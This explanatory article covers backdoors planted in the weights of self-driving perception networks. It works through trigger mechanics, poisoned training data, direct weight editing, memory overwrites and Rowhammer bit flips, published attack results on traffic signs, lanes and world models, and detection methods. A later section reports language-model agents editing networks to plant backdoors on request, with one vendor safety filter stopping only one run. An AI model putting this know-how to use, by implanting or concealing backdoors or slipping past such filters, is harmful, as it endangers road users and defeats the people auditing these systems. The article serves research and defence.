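# Tampering with the Weights of Self-Driving Vision Systems, and Whether It Can Be Detected

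## Camera perception, network weights and backdoors

Weight tampering is the unauthorised alteration of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A self-driving car uses neural networks to turn camera pictures into a description of the road. Their weights are learned from example pictures rather than set by hand. Someone who alters the right weights can produce a network that works normally on almost every picture but fails on a kind they chose in advance. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, or sometimes a trojan. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on backdoors from 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes backdoors that stay dormant in normal testing and activate only when a specific trigger appears.

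### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction with a stop sign, and its camera takes a picture. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, fits its sixth-generation cars with 17-megapixel cameras (Waymo, 2026). A colour picture at that resolution consists of about 51 million numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. These numbers go into a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions, which produces a much shorter list of objects in the picture. For this street, the list might contain a stop sign, a parked car and a pedestrian. Each entry has a label, a box (four numbers that mark a rectangle in the picture) and a score for how strongly the network's output supports that label.

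A network with this kind of output is an object detector. It does the first part of a job that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines as "detecting, recognizing, and classifying objects and events" and then responding to them (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a 2026 letter to Tesla).

A tracking program then matches the new list against the lists from earlier frames, so that a pedestrian who appears in several frames counts as one person with a speed and a direction. Tracking also compensates for brief detection errors. A sign that is missed in a single frame usually stays on the tracker's list, and an object that appears in only one frame may never be added. The planner then predicts where other road users are going and computes a path and a speed for the car, with the speed falling to zero at the stop line. A controller converts that plan into commands for the brakes, throttle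 and steering. The process repeats with each new frame. At 20 frames a second and 50 km/h, the car moves about 70 centimetres between frames.

Real systems do not fully separate these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component combines camera images over time with data from radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. This component outputs detected objects and internal values that have no plain meaning. Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate validation layer checks those trajectories before the car follows them.

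An end-to-end network goes further and maps sensor input directly to driving commands or a path. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, write such a system as

$$y_t = A(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is everything the sensors deliver at time $t$ and $y_t$ is three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. The parts of the network exchange internal values instead of a finished list of objects, so an outsider who wants to know what became of the stop sign may have no entry to look up.

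As of August 2026, driverless services differ in both their sensors and their use of end-to-end networks. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar and rejects a pure end-to-end design. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), and an end-to-end network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge, differ in similar ways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras," according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The Mercedes-Benz CLA has ten cameras, by ArenaEV's count, as well as radar and ultrasonic sensors, and NVIDIA supplies it with an end-to-end network that runs beside a conventional safety system.

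### What weights are, and why reading them tells so little

A network is built from units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −4 and inputs 3 and 1 computes 6 − 4 and outputs 2. If someone changes the −4 to −7, the sum becomes −1 and the unit outputs 0, yet −7 looks no more suspicious than −4.

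A driving network has millions or billions of weights. Training software starts them at arbitrary values (or copies them from an earlier network), runs a labelled picture through the network, compares the output with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of pictures. Engineers choose the architecture (which units feed into which), the training data and the training procedure, and training then produces the weights. The finished network is a function $f(x; w)$ of the picture $x$, with the weights $w$ held fixed. Weight tampering replaces $w$ with different weights $w'$.

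In ordinary program code a line such as "if the sign is a stop sign, brake" has a meaning of its own, and a reviewer can notice if it is missing. A weight has no such meaning apart from the others. Suppose the next layer multiplies the output of the unit above by 5, so that the 2 becomes 10. Now double the unit's own weights, to 4 and −8, and halve the 5 to 2.5. The unit passes on 4, and 4 times 2.5 is again 10. The same holds for every possible input. Two files of weights can therefore differ in nearly every number and compute exactly the same thing, while two files that differ in a handful of numbers can compute different things on the pictures that matter. A reader who scrolls through the numbers has no way to tell which case is which. (Statistics over all the weights may still carry traces of tampering, and some detectors look for them.)

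Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that it is hard to understand how pure end-to-end networks reach a decision. Waymo is arguing for its own design, and its cars also run on large learned networks. The design's object lists and validation layer give engineers more places to check, but they don't make the networks' weights any easier to read.

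### Four ways to get an object wrong

An object detector can miss an object, invent one, put one in the wrong place or give one the wrong label.

A car that misses a stop sign may enter the junction without slowing, and one that misses a vehicle ahead may hit it from behind. Such rear-end collisions happen even without an attacker. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that degrade the cameras of Teslas driving with FSD engaged, and lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In further crashes identified in Tesla's responses, NHTSA found that the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The investigation, still open in July 2026, concerns FSD's failure to detect when its camera view has degraded.

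Sahu and colleagues tested three attacks on the camera images used by two published end-to-end driving networks, on a 1,130-metre route in a simulator. One attack adds ghost objects, which can make a car swerve around nothing or brake hard when the road ahead is clear and traffic is close behind. The other two blur or distort the images. Across the three attacks, the driving score fell by up to 99%. This score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for running a red light). The attacks did not change the networks' weights, and one simulated route is weak evidence about real streets. But the other sensors kept working throughout, so having them was not enough to keep the car driving safely. Disturbing only some of the frames also caused severe failures, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on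 later good frames to correct the errors from bad ones.

A misplaced object is a subtler problem. A simple camera system can estimate distance from the height of a box, because things look smaller further away:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length in pixels} \times \text{real height}}{\text{box height in pixels}}$$

In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres high appears 50 pixels high at a distance of 30 metres. If the network draws the box only 40 pixels high, the calculated distance is 37.5 metres, and a planner that uses this figure starts braking too late. If a box is too far to one side, the system can place a cyclist outside the car's lane while the cyclist is still in it.

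The last kind of error is a wrong label. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page lists a feature that identifies stop signs and slows the car to a stop, with the driver supervising. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, such a feature has no detected stop sign to respond to. Extra sensors help less here than with a missed truck. Waymo, for example, uses lidar for geometry and cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights. A detailed map can help if it already contains the sign, but it can't be expected to contain a temporary stop sign that a road crew put up this morning, which is one of Waymo's examples of what the onboard computer must handle in real time.

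### One stop sign, several terms

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the weights so that the network labels stop signs correctly, except that it labels any stop sign with a certain small sticker as "speed limit". The sticker is the *trigger*, meaning the pattern, object or condition in the input that activates the hidden behaviour. The *backdoor* is that behaviour, which the network shows only when the trigger is present. Researchers have built a network much like this one in the laboratory.

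Two percentages describe how well the attack works. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network labels correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the network does what the attacker wanted. In an invented example, a network that correctly labels 990 of 1,000 pictures of ordinary road signs without the sticker has a clean accuracy of 99%. If it labels 190 of 200 pictures of stop signs with the sticker "speed limit", the attack success rate is 95%. A tester who doesn't know about the sticker can measure only clean accuracy, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden will keep it close to that of an untampered network.

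An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. The attacker leaves the trained weights unchanged and searches for a change to the picture, perhaps a faint pattern over the whole stop sign, that pushes the output to "speed limit". Sahu and colleagues note that hardly perceptible changes can be enough. An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the network first and can then use a simple mark of their own choosing, while one who uses an adversarial example has to work with weaknesses the network already has. In either case, the driver sees a stop sign with something on it and a car that does not stop.

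An untampered network can also acquire a trigger-like weakness in ordinary training, called a *natural backdoor*. If many of the speed-limit signs in the training pictures happened to have a maintenance sticker on the front, the network might learn the sticker as a sign of "speed limit". It would then mislabel a stop sign with the same sticker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds, and they warn that attackers could exploit such accidental shortcuts just like planted ones.

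### When someone can alter the weights, and who can check

An attacker can act at three points, the earliest being before approval, while the developer is still training the network. Reese and colleagues point to public data sets and ready-made networks from third parties, which no single organisation can practically vet in full. An insider could also tamper with the network. Modern development often involves several stages of training. Waymo trains networks that are too big for a car and then trains smaller ones to reproduce their performance, so the weights in the vehicle come from at least two rounds of training, each involving data and people. Anything the attacker plants during training goes through testing with the rest of the network and becomes part of the version the company approves.

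After approval, the weights are stored as a file on servers and sent to vehicles in the factory, in a workshop or over the air. Someone who swaps or edits the file along the way puts an untested network on the road. At this stage there may be a *trusted copy*, a version of the weights known to be the one that passed, and comparing the file with it can in principle expose the change. Digital signatures on software protect the file during storage and delivery.

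While the car is driving, its computer uses a copy of the weights held in memory. An attack or a hardware fault can change bits in that copy without altering the stored file, so checking the file does not reveal the change. Restarting the computer reloads the weights from the file, which undoes the change and erases the evidence of it.

What an auditor can find also depends on access. A *black-box audit* can only feed inputs to the network and read its outputs. An accident investigator with a car but no help from the manufacturer has roughly this level of access, as does a regulator who relies on road tests. The auditor can try stop signs in rain, at dusk, or half covered by a branch, but cannot try every possible image. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions. Sahu and colleagues use "black-box" differently, for attackers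 who cannot even query the network they attack.

In a *white-box audit*, the auditor can also read the architecture and all the weights. The auditor can run the network on a separate computer, watch the values inside it, and calculate how the output would shift if a given pixel or weight changed. This access permits *weight analysis*, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the network. It also makes *trigger inversion* much easier, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that would act as a trigger. White-box access doesn't automatically include the training data or a trusted copy of the network. Reese and colleagues explain that IARPA's programme concentrated on finished networks because many organisations get their networks from outside and have little or no view of how the supplier trained them.

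Whether the weights have been changed and whether the network has hidden behaviour are separate questions. A bit flip in memory may change the weights without noticeably affecting how the network classifies any stop sign. The network that learned its shortcut from maintenance stickers has a hidden behaviour, although nobody tampered with it. If an attacker planted the sticker backdoor before approval, the file in the car will match the approved file exactly, because both contain the backdoor.

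## How altered weights cause failures on chosen inputs only

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must fit an extra behaviour into the network and keep it inactive on ordinary images. Trained networks usually have plenty of spare capacity for both.

### Spare units

One way to measure this spare capacity is to switch off a single unit and check whether the network's answers change. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, tried this on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. In a layer near the output, they could remove any one of 85 of the 128 units without changing any answers on 1,000 check pictures. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, tested filters, the small grids of weights that many vision networks slide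 across a picture. They could disable about 90% of the filters, one at a time, and lose less than 5% accuracy.

An attacker may need only one of the 85 units, although they have some use as a group and removing all of them at once would be a different experiment.

Developers tend to build networks with more units than the task requires, because larger networks often train better. Training also constrains the network's behaviour only on pictures similar to the training pictures. The network still computes an answer for the vast number of other possible pictures, but no label ever corrected those answers. An attacker can change them without lowering the network's score on a test of ordinary pictures.

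### A unit that almost never fires

A toy example shows how one unit can stay silent on nearly everything and still be easy to switch on. Suppose an input $x$ consists of 10,000 numbers, each an independent draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The unit computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x - b)$$

where $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the inputs and ReLU is the usual name for the rule that replaces a negative result with zero. Let the weights have length 1, meaning that their squares add up to 1, and let the threshold $b$ be 6.

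If the weight vector $w$ has length 1, the sum $w \cdot x$ follows the standard bell curve too. The unit fires only if that sum exceeds 6, which happens for about one random input in a billion. Suppose the attacker connects the unit's output to the network's score for "speed limit" through a large weight. When the unit does not fire, it outputs exactly zero, so the network's output is the same as before the change.

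To switch the unit on, the attacker shifts the input in the direction of $w$. A shift of length $s$ in that direction gives

$$w \cdot (x + s\,w) = w \cdot x + s$$

because $w \cdot w = 1$. For a typical input, $w \cdot x$ is close to zero, so a shift of about 6 brings the unit to its threshold. At exactly 6, half of all inputs cross it, and at 8 about 98% do. The typical length of an input is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so the shift is small by comparison. If the weights are all equally large (0.01 or −0.01), a shift of length 8 changes each number by only 0.08. Someone who doesn't know $w$ gets almost nothing from a shift of the same length in a random direction, which typically moves the sum by 0.08 instead of 8.

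The number of dimensions affects how small the shift is relative to the input, but not how rarely the unit fires. With 100 input numbers, the typical input has length 10, and a shift of 6 is more than half of that. With the 51 million numbers of a 17-megapixel colour picture, the typical length is over 7,000, and a shift of 6 is less than a tenth of one percent. Raising $b$ from 6 to 7 makes accidental firing nearly 800 times rarer, and the attacker needs a shift just one unit longer.

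The "one in a billion" figure applies to the toy example and doesn't carry over to real road images. Neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar values, and whole regions of sky or tarmac brighten and darken together, so the sum need not follow a bell curve. If $w$ happens to resemble a common pattern, such as a bright horizon above a dark road, the unit could fire every sunny morning. Consecutive video frames are also similar, so a unit that fires by accident will probably do so many times in a row.

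A sticker used as a trigger also differs from the toy's shift, because it changes a few pixels by a lot rather than every number by a little. A camera also sees the sticker from changing distances and angles. Pixels take whole-number values within a fixed range, while the toy's inputs can take any value. The attacker's unit often sits deep in the network, where its inputs are features computed by earlier layers. The CIFAR-10 network of Tyukin and colleagues had 128 such features, and only about nine were non-zero for an average picture. That leaves far fewer directions in which to hide a trigger than the toy's 10,000. The attacker also cannot set features directly and has to find a picture that produces them.

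### Training on altered data

In the oldest published method, the attacker adds to the training set pictures that contain the trigger and have a wrong label, without having to look at the weights. Ordinary training then finds weights that link the trigger to that label, because this reduces the error on those pictures. BadNets introduced this approach in 2017, and its tests included an experiment with traffic signs.

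In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) measured a backdoor attack as a baseline for a newer one. They started with ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with about 11 million weights, which labelled 91.96% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. They then trained it further on data in which 5% of the pictures had a small white square and the label "aeroplane". Accuracy on clean pictures fell to 90.67%, and the attack success rate was 94.58%.

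More than 99.99% of the weights changed, but that doesn't distinguish tampering from harmless training. When Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on clean data, more than 99.99% of its weights changed as well. The altered pictures are better evidence, if somebody has kept the training set and can recognise them. If the developer trained the network on data containing these pictures from the start, no clean version of the weights ever existed.

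### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who receives a finished network can change the weights directly in its file, without altering the training data. Hong and colleagues did this by building a path from the trigger to the output through units and filters that contribute little to the network's answers on ordinary inputs. They needed 50 to 250 sample pictures, whereas comparable attacks on the training data altered 5–20% of it. In the fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, they used 3–10% of the units.

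The tests covered handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. Every edited network reached an attack success rate of at least 96%, and accuracy usually fell by about three percentage points or less. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept its 92% clean accuracy and reached 100% attack success. A face-recognition network reached 99% on both measures.

Tyukin and colleagues come closest to the toy unit. Their "stealth attack" either adds one ReLU unit to a network or overwrites an existing one. They set a stricter standard for success than Hong and colleagues: the tampered network must give the attacker's answer on a chosen trigger picture, and its output must stay the same on every picture in a check set that the owner keeps secret. They also prove how likely this is. In the simplest version, where the attacker can produce exactly the features they want, the probability of success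 is at least

$$1 - M \cdot \frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)} \cdot \frac{(1-c^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{c}$$

Here $M$ is the number of pictures in the secret set, $n$ is the number of features and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the trigger lies further out in feature space and when the unit's threshold is closer to the trigger. The owner's chance of noticing grows in proportion to $M$, while the factor $(1-c^2)^{(n-1)/2}$ shrinks exponentially with $n$. For 2,500 secret pictures, 200 features and $c = 0.3$, the formula guarantees success at least 98% of the time, but with 50 features it gives no guarantee.

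The guarantee also depends on placing the trigger precisely. In the same 200-feature case, it drops to 95.6% if the trigger's features miss their intended position by up to 1%, to 10.5% for a miss of up to 5%, and to nothing at 10%. The attack can still succeed without the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, which has about nine active features, 13 of 20 attempts with an added unit succeeded. On a small network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, all 20 attempts succeeded with an added unit and 17 of 20 with an overwritten one. When the researchers restricted the MNIST attacks to fewer feature directions, these numbers fell to 10 and 8. Allowing the triggers to lie twice as far out brought them back to 20 and 17.

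Each of these attempts used a single trigger picture and close variants of it, so 17 out of 20 can't be compared directly with an attack success rate over thousands of pictures. A backdoor that needs one particular picture is much less useful to someone attacking a car than one that responds to a sticker on any stop sign.

A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the scene rather than a mark that someone adds. Zehavi and Shamir's *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes simple changes to the weights that make a network err only on specific people, so the trigger is the person's own appearance. The equivalent on a road would be a network that fails on one model of van, and an inspector would not discover that trigger by searching the street for suspicious stickers.

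### Changing the weights in memory

The attacks described so far change the weights in a stored file. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that overwrites weights in the memory of the running computer and leaves the file unchanged. The attacker needs a copy of the network to work out the new values beforehand, and the ability to run software with high privileges on the victim's machine. An attacker with that access to a car has already carried out a serious break-in, but would go on to change the weights for concealment, because an investigator who finds the changed numbers may never work out what they were for.

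One of their four test networks is a driving model with about 2.1 million weights that takes a road picture and outputs a steering angle. The researchers used pictures from Udacity's public driving data set, including 5,614 for testing. They changed ten neighbouring weights in each of the ten layers, about 0.005% of the total. The trigger was a small pattern in the corner of the picture. The network steered right on 99.73% of the triggered pictures, and its accuracy on pictures without the trigger was 98.62%.

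Costales and colleagues scored generously, though, counting any angle within 30 degrees of the correct one as correct, which is a big error on a real road. By the same rule, the untampered network already counted as steering right on 33% of the triggered pictures, because the attacker's target range included many ordinary bends. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly from 98.05%, because the original network had not finished learning and any further training improved it. The result shows that a tiny change can take over a steering output, but gives little indication of how precisely the network steered on clean pictures afterwards.

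Changing ten weights per layer was not always enough. On MNIST, the same method produced 24% attack success and cut clean accuracy from 99% to 88%. For a CIFAR-10 network with 46 million weights, 1,000 weights (0.002%) had to be changed for attack success and clean accuracy to both exceed 90%.

Other researchers have tried to alter weights without privileged software. Rowhammer is a hardware effect in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory flips some of the bits stored in neighbouring rows from 0 to 1 or back. Computers commonly store a weight as 32 bits, eight of which hold an exponent. Flipping one of these eight can turn 0.75 into 1.5 or into $2.6 \times 10^{38}$, depending on which one.

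*TBT* (2019) claimed the first backdoor made by flipping a few bits after deployment. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) claimed the first complete attack of this type on real hardware, and criticised earlier proposals for assuming that Rowhammer can flip any chosen bit. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), by Li, Meng and colleagues, introduced OneFlip, which reduced the number of flips to one for networks that store weights at full precision. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The news article *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip* quotes their average attack success rate as 99.6%, with minimal loss of clean accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) extends the idea to quantized networks, which store weights with fewer bits to save space.

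Even an attack that needs to flip only one bit can fail, because the memory cell holding that bit may not be vulnerable to Rowhammer. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and which ones they are differs from device to device. If the attacker needs one particular bit, the chance that its cell is vulnerable is about one in 2,000, so a practical attack requires many suitable bits to choose from. Rowhammer also flips bits the attacker didn't intend to flip, and one such flip in an exponent can wreck the whole network. *ROBBIN* counts OneFlip among the methods that don't account for these extra flips. Cars may also have memory protection that the test machines lacked. Johnivan reported in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* (August 2025) that nobody had yet seen OneFlip outside the laboratory.

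### Edits by general-purpose AI agents

Editing weights directly used to require a specialist. In November 2026, researchers reported that general-purpose language models can do it from a written request, a method they call weight-space programming. Its first published use, improving a small language model's mathematics, was benign. None of the three backdoor papers discussed here edits a driving network.

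Wang and colleagues gave five language models the weights of a target network and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The editing model had no access to the task's data and could not run the target network or compute gradients (the slopes that training follows). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a working backdoor in all three targets, which were two image classifiers and a language model that sorts news articles. In a small MNIST network with about 235,000 weights, it changed six numbers, which raised the attack success rate from under 1% to 100% and left clean accuracy at 94.99%. In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it changed 0.75% of the weights. The attack success rate was again 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%, nearly the same drop as from training on altered data.

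The other four editors did worse. All four succeeded on the MNIST network, three on the ResNet-18, and none on the language model. DeepSeek's model changed fewer ResNet-18 weights than any other successful editor, but the network's clean accuracy fell to 69%, which a routine test would catch. The paper reports only the edited networks that the models returned, without a full record of attempts, so its results show that such edits are possible, but not how often a request works.

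In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied much larger networks, with up to 4.3 billion weights, that take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. Some screen images for harmful content and others read text in documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 edited the weights and designed the trigger together. Unlike the editors in Wang and colleagues' tests, these agents could run the network they were editing, and did so about 2,200 to 3,600 times per network on the screening tasks. They changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights. The attacks succeeded 93–100% of the time on image screening and 78–100% on reading text, and ordinary performance barely changed. Each completed edit cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filter stopped one run and let the others through.

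The agents often reused units that were inactive on ordinary pictures, the spare capacity that Tyukin and colleagues had measured. Their triggers were very faint, with no pixel more than four brightness levels from its original value. Such a faint trigger works for someone who uploads an image file, but a car's camera would have to detect it through glare, distance and motion blur, which these experiments didn't test. Even a change in picture shape could weaken the attack. For one network, the success rate fell to 55% on tall, narrow receipts.

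The third paper studies language-model agents rather than vision systems. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed seven units in a model with eight billion weights and made it issue a malicious command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases. An AI coding agent had found the underlying idea in February 2026, but the researchers developed it into a specialised method, so this is only partly a case of an AI doing the editing. A larger model was harder to control. The attack succeeded 51% of the time with the same small amount of fitting data and 84% of the time with about a hundred times as much.

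### Measurements and traces

| Attack | Network and data | Weights changed | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered training data (Wang and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | over 99.99% | 91.96% → 90.67% | 94.58% |
| Direct editing (Hong and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | selected units and filters | 92% → 92% | 100% |
| Stealth attack (Tyukin and colleagues) | small network, MNIST | one unit, well under 1% | no change on the secret set | 17 of 20 attempts |
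| Memory overwrite (Costales and colleagues) | steering network, Udacity | 0.005% | 98.05% → 98.62% | 99.73% |
| Memory overwrite (Costales and colleagues) | larger network, CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 95.01% → 92.15% | 92.79% |
| Bit flip (Li and colleagues) | several, including traffic signs | one bit | minimal loss | 99.6% on average |
| AI edit (Wang and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.75% | 91.96% → 90.53% | 100% |
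| AI edit (Dabholkar and colleagues) | ShieldGemma 2, harmful images | 0.0003% | 0.67 → 0.67 (task score) | 99% |

Only the steering network drives anything. The traffic-sign networks are the next most relevant to driving, and most of the others classify thumbnails or digits. Attacks that work about equally well differ by a factor of more than 100,000 in the share of weights they change, so that share is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is.

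If someone edits the file after approval, comparing it with a trusted copy immediately reveals even six altered numbers, and their position shows an investigator where to look. Comparing files does not reveal a change made only in memory. Without a trusted copy, the investigator has to rely on weight analysis, which can detect a small edit more easily because a few units have to change a lot.

Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights. The agent could not run the network or compare it with an original. It flagged every edited network and none of the clean ones, mainly because a few layers contained unusually large values while neighbouring layers looked smooth. The experiments had produced only seven edited networks from five originals, so the perfect score is based on very few cases. A detector built by an AI agent did less well on Zeng and colleagues' language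 models, catching 91.4% of the edited versions and raising false alarms on 9.7% of the clean ones. Researchers have also designed some edits specifically to escape known detectors, and success against ordinary edits is weak evidence that a detector would catch them.

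## Experiments on traffic signs, lanes and object detection

Researchers have planted backdoors in networks that read signs, find lanes, predict traffic and plan paths. Most of these experiments measure the network's output alone, and only a few use the tampered network to drive a real or simulated vehicle.

### Traffic signs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the best-known experiment and one of the oldest. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and then tests it only on ordinary pictures. They used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes boxes where a sign might be and then labels the contents of each box. It had to sort the signs in 8,612 US road pictures into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added mislabelled pictures of signs with a sticker-sized mark to the training set.

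Three tampered networks, each trained to respond to a different mark, labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 90.0% for the untampered network and 87.1% to 90.2% for the tampered ones, close enough to pass a routine check. But in the network with the lowest average, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a tester could have noticed by scoring each kind of sign separately.

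A mark on a sign also makes an untampered network somewhat less accurate. In a second experiment, where the attacker wanted any wrong label, the untampered network's accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on marked ones. The tampered network's accuracy on marked signs was 1.3%.

Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a mark on it near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, so it is weak evidence of how the network would label the sign from a car approaching at speed.

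The backdoor partly survived retraining. The researchers kept the early layers of a tampered US network and retrained the last ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones, while a network retrained from an untampered US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. A developer who starts from someone else's network can therefore inherit a weakness without handling an altered picture. In both the US and the Swedish network, groups of units near the end of the picture-processing layers became active only when the mark was present. An auditor can find such units by comparing the network's responses to pictures with and without the mark, but only if they know what the mark is.

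*BadNets* measured only wrong labels, so it does not show whether the same method can make an object detector commit other errors, such as missing an object. IARPA's programme later also used traffic-sign networks to test backdoor detectors.

### Lanes

A lane detector outputs the lines on either side of each lane, usually as a series of points, so a backdoor makes it misplace the lines rather than mislabel an object. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked four published lane detectors that work in different ways. Their trigger was a group of ordinary roadside objects in an arrangement they could not find in common driving data sets. They altered between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public lane data set.

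To score the attack, they measured the angle between the true lane and the detected one. On 50 pictures without the trigger, the tampered detectors were off by 0.5 to 2.7 degrees on average, about the same as untampered ones. On the same pictures with the trigger, the average error was 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, depending on the detector, while untampered detectors stayed within about 3 degrees. Altering only 20 training pictures was enough to cause errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees. A car following a lane that was 23 degrees off would move about 3.9 metres sideways for every 10 metres travelled, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

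In a second version, the altered training pictures look correctly labelled to a human reviewer. When the training software shrinks them to the size the network needs, their content changes and no longer matches the labels. With the trigger present, the errors were 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. Reviewers could expose this attack by checking the shrunken copies instead of the originals.

Han and colleagues then tried the tampered detectors on two vehicles, a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. On the small vehicle, the detector marked a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, so the vehicle turned left and hit the trees at the roadside. The researchers document these drives with pictures and videos, which are good evidence that a trigger can lead to a collision, but they give no success rate over repeated runs, so there is little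 indication of how often it would.

Backdoors like this one may be less reliable in varied conditions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that earlier attacks on lane detectors had limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changed. Their trigger resembles dirt on the road or the lens, and its average success rate in digital and physical tests was 25.15% higher than with earlier methods. Such a trigger would complicate an accident investigation, because ordinary dirt on a lens can also make a camera system fail. It is also risky for the attacker, since real dirt might set off the backdoor while the developer is still testing the car.

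### Language, predicted video and other cars' movements

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and can describe a scene or recommend an action. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a visual trigger with a text trigger. It reports an average attack success rate of 90% on DriveVLM-Large, with 2.5% of the training data altered and no false activations. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as the trigger. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier attack, BadVLMDriver, that relies on physical objects in the scene. When the model outputs a sentence or a recommendation, we can't tell from the success rate alone how the car would have moved.

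In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of video so that a second network can plan a path. Their model receives four camera frames and predicts the next four. In 5% of the training clips, they inserted a certain kind of rider into the first four frames but not the next four. The model learned to predict that such riders would vanish. The researchers did not tamper with the path-planning network's training data.

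They tested the pair on clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with the trigger in all four input frames. In 92.5% of cases, the predicted video contained no rider. In 90.3%, the planned path had the car continue straight or speed up when it should have slowed or stopped. Both happened in 86.2% of cases.

If all three rates refer to the same clips, the planner carried on in 93% of the clips where the rider vanished and in 55% of the rest. The 55% is surprisingly high. It may include clips where the rider disappeared from only some of the four predicted frames, but it could also be that the vanishing rider does not explain every unsafe path. Because the clips are recordings, a dangerous plan never changed where the car was.

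A trigger need not be visible in any single picture. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other vehicles as triggers, such as two cars overtaking at once. They planted backdoors in five driving agents trained on recorded driving, and tested them in the MetaDrive simulator with six combinations of trigger and dangerous response, such as a sudden left turn. At first, a backdoor meant for two overtaking cars also activated when only one car overtook. The researchers corrected this by adding similar but harmless manoeuvres to the training data, with the right response. This makes the backdoor less likely to be discovered by accident in road testing, because manoeuvres that only resemble the trigger no longer activate it.

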